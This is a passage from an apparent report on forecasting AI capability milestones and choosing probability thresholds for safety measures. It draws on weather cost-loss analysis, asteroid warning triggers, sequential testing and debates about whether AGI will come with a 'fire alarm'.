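The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Organisers favour benchmarks that are new, hard and popular with AI companies. A score of 2% has almost no room to fall, and companies work hard to raise widely watched scores. Anthropic, for example, often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces new models. These studies rarely cover abilities that nobody has turned into a benchmark, such as judging which research project is worth a year's work, so they would provide little evidence if forecasters have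 been too optimistic about those abilities.

The results used to score forecasts can also change. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later revised it to 72.6%, which made a modest underestimate larger. A July 2025 update, made after the forecasts but before the result, had also changed most of OSWorld's tasks. On FrontierMath, respondents saw a starting score of 25% for o3, which OpenAI had measured itself, but the outcome was based on Epoch AI's own tests, where o3's best score was 18.7%. The RE-Bench forecast was almost perfect, but the top score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro, and the forecast might have been too low if anyone had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

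*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found measurement problems throughout the records that forecasters use. Some new versions of benchmarks used a different scale from the old ones, testers changed their procedures, and many repeated observations came from a small number of sources. A forecast that appears to be off by five points on one benchmark may therefore be correct. The errors in the Cybench and revenue forecasts are too large for these problems to explain.

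Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to who is right about the largest milestones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Both groups may make the same short-term forecasts, because a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores mean little.

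The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Small probabilities and good averages

The State of AI Report's authors admit that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing." The arithmetic bears them out. If a forecaster says p for a group of milestones and a fraction q of them arrive, her average Brier score is

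q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster gives the same probability to many milestones, her average Brier score is the score she would get by stating the true frequency, plus a penalty for stating something else. Suppose she gives 4% to each of many dangerous milestones, and 12% of them arrive. Her average is 0.1056 + 0.0064, or 0.112. That is much better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%, and only slightly worse than the 0.106 she would get by saying 12%. But a company that acts at 10% would have prepared for none of these milestones, when it should have prepared for all of them.

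The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 4% when the true probability is 12% as much as a forecast of 50% when the true probability is 58%. The second mistake would rarely change a decision. The logarithmic score distinguishes the two better, penalizing the first more than four times as heavily.

A single large miss also has little effect on an average score over many questions. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% probability, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. Averaged over 38 questions, that difference changes the overall score by 0.003. So the two groups could be found about equally accurate overall even though the experts gave an important event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

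It takes many questions to check whether a forecaster's low probabilities are accurate. Suppose she gives each of 20 independent milestones a 4% chance, but the true rate is 12%. On average, 2.4 of them will arrive, but there is still a 29% chance that at most one does, which would be consistent with her forecasts. To detect her error, someone would need to group her forecasts by stated probability, as Brier did with rain forecasts, and have far more than 20 in the lowest group. Forecasters have rarely made that many such predictions about AI.

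### Whether to correct for slowness

There is a reasonable case for assuming that forecasters will again predict milestones too late, and for moving their dates earlier. People with quite different backgrounds made the same error in contests that began in 2021 and 2022, in the 2023 follow-up and on LEAP's panel. Some of the causes are known, such as not extending trends or treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small, and people who haven't noticed these habits will presumably keep them.

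Some of the error may be specific to this period, though. Progress sped up after 2024, so forecasters who extended the older trend were bound to predict milestones too late for a while. If that was a one-time change, they have now seen it, and permanently adjusting their forecasts to correct for it would be wrong. The speed-up can't explain all of the error, because the errors of 2021 to 2023 came before it.

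A more serious objection to correcting forecasts for past errors is that forecasters learn from those errors themselves. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may now turn out too high. Anyone who adds a correction to forecasts like these adjusts for the same errors twice, as the AI Digest respondents who overshot after o3 may have done on a smaller scale.

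How much of a past error to correct for depends on how much independent evidence there is. Suppose that 20 milestones arrived, on average, in half the time that a panel had predicted, and that the panel now expects another one in 24 months. A full correction gives 12 months. A careful one applies only a share of it:

share = B² / (B² + S² × (r + (1 − r)/n))

B is the size of lasting bias the company would have considered normal before seeing the record, and S is how much the errors on single milestones vary, both measured in doublings of the waiting time. With B = 0.5 (a factor of about 1.4), S = 1 (a factor of 2) and independent errors, the share is 83%, and the 24 months become about 13 or 14. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the share falls to 32%, and the 24 months become about 19. The company has to choose B and S by judgment, but under most plausible values the correlation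 makes the correction considerably smaller.

Correcting the cause of a forecasting error is usually better than adjusting the forecast. If a panel's date implies that progress will slow to a third of its measured rate, the company can ask the panelists why. If they expect spending on computing to run out, their date reflects a view about the future, and the company should leave the forecast alone. If they never compared their date with the trend, the company should start from the trend instead. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend was at least as accurate as the participants' combined judgment. This approach also avoids moving up the dates in forecasts about public opinion or the wider economy, which the record gives little reason to do.

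Correcting a probability is harder than correcting a date. If the company thinks its forecasters underestimate the pace of progress and doubles their odds, their median rises from 5% to 9.5%, just below its threshold. If it triples the odds, the median rises to 13.6% and the company acts. The company can't use the tournament's four AI results to choose a multiplier, because all four happened and the best-fitting multiplier is therefore infinite. To estimate a sensible one, it would need the outcomes of many milestones that forecasters had put near 5%, including those that were forgotten because they never happened.

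## The probability at which acting pays

Doubling the odds raised our company's median forecast to 9.5%, just below its 10% threshold for acting. The decision depends as much on that threshold as on the forecast, so the company needs a good reason for choosing 10%. Meteorologists worked out how to set such a threshold a century ago, because people who use weather forecasts must choose many times a year whether to pay for protection now or risk a larger loss later.

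Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the rule to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Few people knew of the paper until Liljas and Murphy (1994) described it in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*. By then, others had derived the same rule. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits it to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier.

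### The cost-loss rule

Suppose safeguards cost C, and a dangerous milestone causes a loss L if it arrives when the company is unprepared. The safeguards avert a share e of that loss. If the milestone has probability p, acting has an expected cost of C + p(1 − e)L, and not acting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C/(eL)

For our company, C is 10, L is 200 and e is 0.5. The safeguards avert 100 units of loss, so the threshold is 10/100, or 10%.

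| Probability of the milestone | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 30 | 40 |

The company can get the same answer by comparing a false alarm with a miss. A false alarm costs 10 more than correct restraint, which costs nothing. A miss costs 200. A hit costs 110, because the company pays 10 for the safeguards and still suffers the 100 units of loss that they can't prevent. A miss is therefore 90 worse than a hit. Acting pays when p × 90 is greater than (1 − p) × 10, which puts the threshold at

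10/(10 + 90) = 10%

A common mistake is to compare the 10 with the full loss of 200, which gives a threshold of about 5% but assumes the safeguards work perfectly.

The second form also covers measures that cost less when the danger never appears. If the company could recover 4 of its 10 units after a false alarm, perhaps by reselling equipment, the threshold would fall to 6/(6 + 90), or about 6%.

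### A ladder of actions

The threshold is the ratio of cost to loss, so people who trust the same forecast should act on it at different probabilities if their ratios differ. Richardson lists ratios from studies of real decisions, including 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore protect the crop when the chance of rain is above 3%, even though most people would ignore a chance that small.

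A forecaster who says only "rain" or "no rain" sets the same threshold for everyone. Carter points out that naming the likelier event implicitly assumes that protection costs half as much as the loss. In one of Richardson's examples, yes/no rain forecasts for five days ahead gave users up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts if their ratio of protection cost to loss was near 30%. Users with ratios below 20% or above 60% got no benefit. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a threshold. A company that announces only that its model "probably" lacks a dangerous ability also prevents readers from applying their own thresholds, because the statement could mean a 2% or a 45% chance that the model has the ability.

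A single company also has several measures to choose from. Suppose the losses would now total 300 units if the capability arrived while the company was unprepared. Of these, 100 would come from misuse inside the company, which monitoring would catch; 100 from theft of the model, which security safeguards would prevent; and 100 from misuse by customers, which halting the release would avoid.

| Measure | Cost | Further loss averted | Pays from |
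|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Safeguards | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Halted release | 50 | 100 | 50% |

So the level of confidence that justifies acting depends on the action. At 5% the company should monitor, at 20% it should add the safeguards, and at 60% it should also halt the release. The total expected costs confirm this.

| Probability | Do nothing | Monitor | Monitor and safeguard | All three |
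|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 11 | 16 | 61 |
| 20% | 60 | 41 | 31 | 61 |
| 60% | 180 | 121 | 71 | 61 |

The calculation works because each measure averts a different part of the loss. If all three averted the same 100 units, nothing beyond monitoring would be worth adding. Real measures usually overlap to some extent, so better safeguards weaken the case for halting the release. If the safeguards also blocked half of the misuse by customers, halting the release would avert only 50 more units at a cost of 50, and it would be worthwhile only if the milestone were certain.

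The calculation already includes the cost of a disaster. Always going one rung higher than the calculation justifies, as a margin of safety, counts that cost twice, unless the company has a separate reason to fear large losses. Carter tested a strategy like this on airport forecasts for Seattle, which sorted the height of the cloud base into five categories. Preparing for the forecast category cost 10.9% of the losses that protection could have prevented, and preparing for one category worse cost 13.2%. Using the full probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost reduced the figure to 10.3%.

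A loss that would bankrupt a company is worse for it than ten losses a tenth as large. Richardson describes how such a company can find its threshold, the probability at which it should act. The company asks what chance of suffering the full loss would be exactly as bad as paying for complete protection. If the answer is 4%, its threshold is 4%, even if the protection costs 10% of the loss. This method also works when the losses are lives or political stability, because nobody has to put a price on them.

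### Measures that only partly work

The share e is easy to overlook, but it can change the decision. If the safeguards averted only a tenth of the original 200-unit loss, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. If they averted a twentieth, acting would never be worthwhile.

A measure's effectiveness depends partly on what other companies do. A company that withholds a dangerous model prevents little harm if a rival releases a similar one the next month. If our company expects this to halve the benefit of its safeguards, its threshold doubles to 20%. Its rivals can make the same calculation about our company, so all of them may do less than if they had agreed on common rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for all companies, partly to reduce this competitive pressure.

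### False alarms and trust

A threshold of 10% means accepting many false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should cry "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false, and in the fable the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

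When people respond less after false alarms, a weak warning wastes effort and also makes later warnings less effective. The best threshold is then higher than the ordinary one, the ratio of cost to loss. Roulston and Smith first consider a simple case in which every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold. If protection is very cheap, the best threshold in this case is about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look far too high under the ordinary rule.

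This is a weak argument for waiting until a dangerous AI milestone is 60% likely. Roulston and Smith assumed how people would respond to false alarms, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. They also found that raising the threshold saves less than 5% when people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, as they certainly are for the gravest AI milestones.

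The argument also applies only to warnings that someone else has to act on. A government that asks hospitals to prepare for AI-assisted attacks should worry about its credibility, but a company can switch on its own monitoring whether or not anyone else believes the threat is real. The government could publish its probability estimate along with the warning, so that a hospital with cheap defences can act at 5% and another can wait until the probability is higher.

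### Private and social thresholds

So far L has included everyone's losses. A company that looks only at its own accounts will leave out the harm to outsiders. If it bears a share s of the loss, its private threshold is

C/(s × eL)

A company that bears a tenth of the loss therefore has a threshold ten times as high as society's. It would start monitoring at 10% instead of 1%, add safeguards only at 100%, and never halt a release. This would happen even if everyone at the company were careful and estimated the probability correctly.

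A regulator could correct this with a fine for being unprepared. For the safeguards, a fine of 90 on top of the company's own share of 10 would restore the avertable loss to 100 and the threshold to 10%. The fine works only if the company can pay it and investigators can trace the harm to the company's model. For losses larger than the company's total assets, requiring the safeguards in advance is more reliable.

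The company may also leave out some of the costs of acting. Computing power is the main example. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that extra computing power for safety research has to be taken from serving customers or developing stronger models. If customers get slower or less capable service, they bear part of C. If the safeguards cost the company 10 and its customers another 5, the company's threshold is 10% but society's is 15%. A regulator who counts all the losses but only the company's costs will order protection at too low a probability.

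In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) think regulators are the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable, because society bears the harm. They also warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One remedy they discuss is to split a risk into steps and have a different assessor estimate each, so that no one assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it.

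### What a wrong probability costs

The rule assumes well-calibrated forecasts. Suppose the forecasters say 5% but the milestone arrives in 20% of such cases. Our company does nothing, at an expected cost of 40 units, when acting would have cost 30. If they say 20% and the true figure is 5%, the company acts at an expected cost of 15, when doing nothing would have cost 10.

A forecasting error doesn't change the decision if the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold. A company with a 10% threshold will buy the safeguards whether forecasters say 30% or 60%, so it gains nothing by settling which is right, unless it is also considering halting a release, which could have a higher threshold.

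A company that knows about a bias can correct for it by replacing each stated probability with how often events given that probability usually happen, as Richardson recommends for weather forecasts. Moving from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.75. If the same multiplier applies to other low forecasts, a true probability of 10% corresponds to a stated probability of about 2.3%, and the company should act whenever its forecasters give a higher probability than that. Weather forecasters can base such a correction on thousands of past cases. Forecasts of AI milestones have often been too low, but there are few independent tests, so the multiplier is mostly a judgment.

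### How asteroid watchers set their triggers

Asteroid monitoring is one of the few fields that publish the probability at which they will act on a rare disaster. Two bodies set up on the recommendation of the United Nations do this work: the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) prepares ways to deflect them. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) gives three triggers.

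| Action | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit |
| Plan emergency measures on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Plan a space mission | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

These triggers form a ladder, but a space mission has a lower trigger than emergency planning on the ground, even though it sounds more expensive. This order makes sense under the cost-loss rule. The mission trigger starts only the planning, and larger asteroids do more damage. A mission also needs decades of lead time, so a late start might achieve nothing. Emergency planners need to know roughly where the asteroid would land. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains that this becomes possible at about 10%. Planning earlier would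 avert very little, so e in the rule is close to zero.

The bodies didn't derive their numbers from costs and losses, though. They call 1% a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late, and say people can understand it. A 1% trigger would be right if a warning cost a hundredth of the loss it averts. It probably costs much less, so applying the rule more strictly would lead IAWN to issue warnings earlier, unless frequent warnings made the public trust them less.

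IAWN first used the warning trigger on January 29, 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers had discovered it a month earlier and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives the probability that it would hit Earth in December 2032.

| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| January 27 | 1.2% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 23 | 0.004% |

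The probability rose at first because new observations ruled out orbits that missed Earth, so the orbits that hit made up a growing share of those that remained. It collapsed when observations began to rule out the orbits that hit as well. The European Space Agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8%, and the agency reports in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* that observations from one large telescope halved that estimate the next day.

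The warning mainly led to modest steps. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how IAWN coordinated scarce time on the world's largest telescopes so that observers didn't duplicate each other's work. The probability never came near the 10% trigger for emergency planning. The false alarm was to be expected, since an asteroid with a 3% chance of impact has a 97% chance of missing.

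AI companies could copy the habit of writing down, before any alarm, which probability leads to which action, but copying the 1% threshold would not be enough. Three centres calculated the asteroid's probability of impact from its orbit and agreed closely, whereas our company's five forecasters gave answers from 1% to 60%. A company can nearly always find someone who puts a dangerous AI milestone above 1%, so a numerical trigger for AI also needs a rule about whose probabilities count and how to combine them.

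### Where the costs and losses come from

A company can estimate C fairly well for simple measures such as monitoring, because it can record the computing power they use, as OpenAI did. The effect of a delay on C is harder to estimate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that taking computing power from the development of stronger models also delays everything those models would provide. Someone who expects them to cure diseases will count the delay as a large loss, while someone who expects them to be dangerous may count it as a benefit.

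Estimates of L are much weaker. Cybercrime has the best data, and Anterola and colleagues use it to estimate the harm from a model in dollars. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance that one succeeds and by the harm it does. The AI's contribution is the difference between this total with the model and without it. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI came to only $16.6 billion in 2024.

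Suppose a model would increase cybercrime losses by 2% for a year, and safeguards costing $200 million would prevent half of that increase. The safeguards would avert losses equal to 1% of the baseline.

| Annual cost of cybercrime | Loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (reported to the FBI) | $166 million | Never pays |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 20% |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | 4% |
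| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 2% |

Even within the 90% interval, the threshold varies by a factor of ten. The 2% increase is a bigger problem, because nobody has measured such an increase. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of limiting access as illustrative guesses. They found too little evidence to give any figure for biological weapons.

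Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for this weakness. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare or may be ones nobody has thought of. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions about AI but not settle them.

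How much to give up to prevent the gravest losses depends even more on assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a society should give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid human extinction from AI, even if the risk is about 1%. Comparing only average consumption would give a figure of about 1%. Most of the difference comes from the model's assumption about how strongly people dislike very large losses. The calculation also assumes that the spending removes the danger entirely, which no known safety measure does.

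When L is uncertain, the rule uses its average, which can be far above the middle estimate. If our company thinks that losses of 20, 200 and 2,000 are equally likely, the average is 740, and its threshold is 2.7% instead of the 10% that the middle value gives. Nearly all of that change comes from the highest figure, which is usually the one with the least evidence. The problem is worse when the estimate includes a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

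It often helps to turn the calculation around. With a forecast of 5%, safeguards that cost 10 and avert half the loss pay if L is above

10/(0.05 × 0.5) = 400

The company's managers may not be able to say whether the loss would be 200 or 740, but they can discuss whether it would exceed 400. If monitoring costs 1 and also averts half the loss, it pays if the loss would exceed 40. Anyone who accepts the forecast and thinks the loss would exceed 40 can agree to start monitoring, even if they disagree about the safeguards.

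## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

The choice so far has been between acting and not acting, but the company can often run another test before deciding. Testing first makes sense if the result could change the decision and safeguards ordered after the test would still provide most of their benefit.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a dangerous milestone has a 20% chance of arriving and would cause a loss of 100 units. Safeguards cost 10 and, if the company orders them now, avert 80% of the loss. Acting now therefore has an expected cost of

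10 + 0.20 × 20 = 14

while doing nothing costs 20. In three months the company can run a test that comes out positive in 80% of the cases where the milestone is coming and 10% of the cases where it isn't. If the company waits, it will order the safeguards only after a positive result.

| Milestone | Test | Chance | Cost if late safeguards avert 60% | Cost if they avert 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
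| Coming | Positive | 16% | 50 | 70 |
| Coming | Negative | 4% | 100 | 100 |
| Not coming | Positive | 8% | 10 | 10 |
| Not coming | Negative | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | | 12.8 | 16 |

Waiting is better than acting now only if late safeguards would still avert more than 52.5% of the loss.

The value of information is how much the expected cost of a decision falls if the company gathers evidence first. In the 60% case it is 14 − 12.8, or 1.2 units, so the company should pay at most 1.2 for the test. If the result were available today, the expected cost would be 9.6 and the test would be worth 4.4, so the three-month delay reduces the test's value by nearly three-quarters. In the 40% case, even a perfect test would leave the expected cost at 0.20 × (10 + 60) = 14, the same as acting now.

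A test is worth nothing if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. After a negative result, the milestone still has a 5.3% chance. If the safeguards cost 1 unit instead of 10, they would be worth adopting even at that probability, so the company would have no reason to wait for the test.

Without a test, this company would act above 12.5%, by the cost-loss rule. With the test on offer, it has two thresholds.

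| Late safeguards avert | Do nothing | Wait for the test | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 23% | Above 23% |
| 40% | Below 4% | 4% to 16% | Above 16% |

All these figures assume the milestone doesn't arrive during the three months. Suppose it might, and that the company would then suffer the whole loss, which safeguards ordered today would have reduced. In the 60% case, waiting is worse than acting now once the chance of arrival during the wait exceeds 3%. If the 20% probability covers the coming year and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of arrival in the first three months is 5.4%. Waiting then costs about 15, and the company should act now.

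### Decisions that nobody can undo

The example treats all 10 units as spent once the company adds the safeguards. Suppose 6 of the 10 are running costs, which stop if the company removes the safeguards. It can then act now, run the test in three months, and remove them after a negative result. That saves 6 units in 76% of cases but leaves the company exposed in the 4% where the test misses a real danger. The expected cost is 12.6, which is slightly better than waiting even when late safeguards avert 60%. A company that can reverse its precautions can act while it gathers evidence, as Anthropic did with the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

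Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power company can't recover the money it spends on scrubbers if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, so there is also a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

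A decision about AI can involve both irreversible spending and irreversible harm. A company can't recover the money it spends on a new secure data centre, and it can't undo the theft of its model weights.

Pindyck calculates how large the first effect can be. In his model a government can make a permanent cut in a pollutant at a sunk cost, while the harm from each unit of pollution drifts randomly over time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis tells the government to act as soon as the expected benefit equals the cost. Once he allows for the option to wait, the harm must first reach

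γ/(γ − 1)

times that level, where γ is a number that falls as uncertainty grows. With 4% interest, no overall trend in the harm and typical swings of 20% a year, γ is 2 and the government should wait until the harm is twice as large. With swings of 40% the multiplier is 3.7.

Those multipliers would be a poor guide to protecting model weights. In the pollution model, damage builds gradually and the government can stop adding to it at any time, whereas one theft of weights can cause most of the loss in a day. Pindyck also describes an earlier model by the economist Charles Kolstad, in which pollution is permanent. If cutting pollution involves no sunk cost, a government that expects to learn faster should pollute less today, but if part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can push the decision either way, depending on the numbers.

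Whether to act now or wait depends partly on how quickly evidence improves compared with how quickly the danger grows. For climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could tip suddenly. AI milestones can combine slow learning with fast change, which favours acting early.

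In debates about AI, "waiting" can mean delaying safeguards, which adds risk, or delaying a release, which usually reduces it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* uses an economic model to study how fast society should adopt something like generative AI while learning about its dangers, and finds that gradual adoption is best. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical growth is faster. That conclusion assumes that people can learn about the harms while holding back. Some harms show up only in use, so a company that keeps a model entirely to itself will learn little about them. It can learn more from a limited release.

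### When to stop testing

A company that decides to wait also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed collecting cases until they are strong enough to support one action or the other. The tester first chooses what risks of error to accept, for example a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. After each result she updates the likelihood ratio for danger against no danger. She then follows a simple rule:

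- At (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18 or above, stop and act.
- At 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105 or below, stop and stand down.
- Anywhere in between, test again.

Suppose a dangerous model would succeed at half of a set of break-in exercises and a harmless one at a fifth. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the first four exercises are successes, the ratio reaches 39 and the company acts; if the first five are failures, it falls to 0.095 and the company stands down. Results are usually mixed, and the test takes roughly a dozen exercises on average. A test with the number of exercises fixed in advance would need 21 to meet the same limits on error. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

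The rule also lets a company check the results as often as it likes. With an ordinary fixed-size test, someone who checks after every exercise and stops at the first alarming result will raise too many false alarms. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes newer methods whose error limits hold however often people check. One can think of these methods as betting against the claim that the model is harmless, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. A bettor who starts with $1 would then have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

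If the company wants both error rates to be ten times lower, its limits become 198 and 0.010, and the average number of exercises rises to about 25. At one exercise a week, the average wait grows from about three months to nearly six.

Error rates of 5% and 10% are common in research, but they don't suit a company that could suffer a large loss. They require a likelihood ratio of 18 before the company acts, which would raise a 20% starting probability to 82%. A company that should act above 12.5%, or above 23% if a good test is on the way, has no reason to wait for 82%. If it accepts a 30% chance of a false alarm and only a 2% chance of a miss, it acts at a ratio of 3.3 and needs an average of six or seven exercises to recognise a dangerous model.

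The calculation counts each exercise as separate evidence. If the model fails all of them because the testers gave it poor tools, the company learns little more from ten failures than it would from one.

### Lead time and late evidence

Work on a safeguard that takes six months to build has to start at least six months before the danger, and the evidence for starting may already be old. METR measures the time horizons of public models, so its results don't show outsiders what companies have but haven't released. METR also has limited capacity, so it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model.

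Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger task set it had introduced in January as nearly saturated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

The measurements may also be too low. ErnestScribbler found that counting human testers' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If horizons double every 131 days, models reached any given level seven to ten weeks earlier than METR's figures suggest.

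These delays shorten the time a company can wait before acting. Suppose the latest measurement, taken 60 days ago, put the best model three doublings below a dangerous level, and safeguards take 180 days to put in place. The company can then wait only as long as three doublings take, minus 240 days.

| Doubling time | From measurement to danger | Left for waiting | Start when models are this far below the danger |
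|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 588 days | 348 days | 1.2 doublings |
| 131 days | 393 days | 153 days | 1.8 doublings |
| 89 days | 267 days | 27 days | 2.7 doublings |

When the doubling time falls from 131 days to 89, the dangerous level arrives about a third sooner. But the time left for waiting shrinks by more than four-fifths, from 153 days to 27, which no longer leaves room for a three-month test. The last column shows how early the trigger has to be. If the dangerous level is a time horizon of 8 hours, the company must start acting when the horizon reaches about 3.4 hours on the slowest trend and 1.2 hours on the fastest.

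Fast progress also makes late safeguards less useful. In the example with the 20% milestone, waiting is worthwhile as long as the share of the loss averted falls by no more than 27.5 percentage points, from 80% to 52.5%. If the share falls by 5 points a month, the company can wait five and a half months. If it falls by 10 points a month, the company can wait less than three months, so a three-month test would take too long.

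For some purchases, fast progress is a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a business that can install an AI system now or later. A system installed now captures only part of the improvement in later models, because the business has built it around today's models. In the simplest version, where the business learns nothing from running the system, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance that installing later will pay off is greater than the share of improvement that an early system captures. This would be the case if the chance were 70% and the share 40%.

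Safeguards have some of the same problem, since a filter tuned to one model may work badly on the next. But a company that waits for better safeguards may be unprotected when it needs them, whereas a business that waits for better software loses only a few months of profit. The company can also build safeguards that are easy to adapt, and in Tewari's model adaptability is what makes committing early worthwhile.

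### The fire alarm argument

Many people intend to act on AI once the danger is clear, but Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that it will never be clear in the way they expect. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

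Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but the alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing.

He expected no such signal for AGI, because people could dispute every sign. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, for example, observers learned mostly that a machine could play chess without being generally intelligent. People close to a breakthrough can also fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Anyone further from the work has even less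 evidence, since the date depends on what the best-informed team knows.

He also doubted that people who made confident long-range forecasts had thought much about them. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

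One reader compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Even just before the last roll, the player expects to need twenty more. If AGI has a constant hazard rate, as the LEAP experts' dates roughly imply, waiting gives no warning. But the comparison leaves out visible progress, such as the lengthening of AI's time horizon before it reaches a given level.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but rejects the rest of Yudkowsky's account. Grace (2021) points out that even fire alarms often don't work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms get people out partly by waking them, and partly because a school or employer decided long before any fire that everyone must leave. Whoever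 made that decision had no reason to worry about looking scared.

She also argues that societies usually respond to danger without any single signal. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few people and spread. The US National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Scientists' worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, grew in a similar way, although some colleagues objected until the end. Grace advises people to keep reading the evidence and correct for the bias towards calm. She doesn't think the lack of an alarm is a reason for someone who was unconvinced to start acting.

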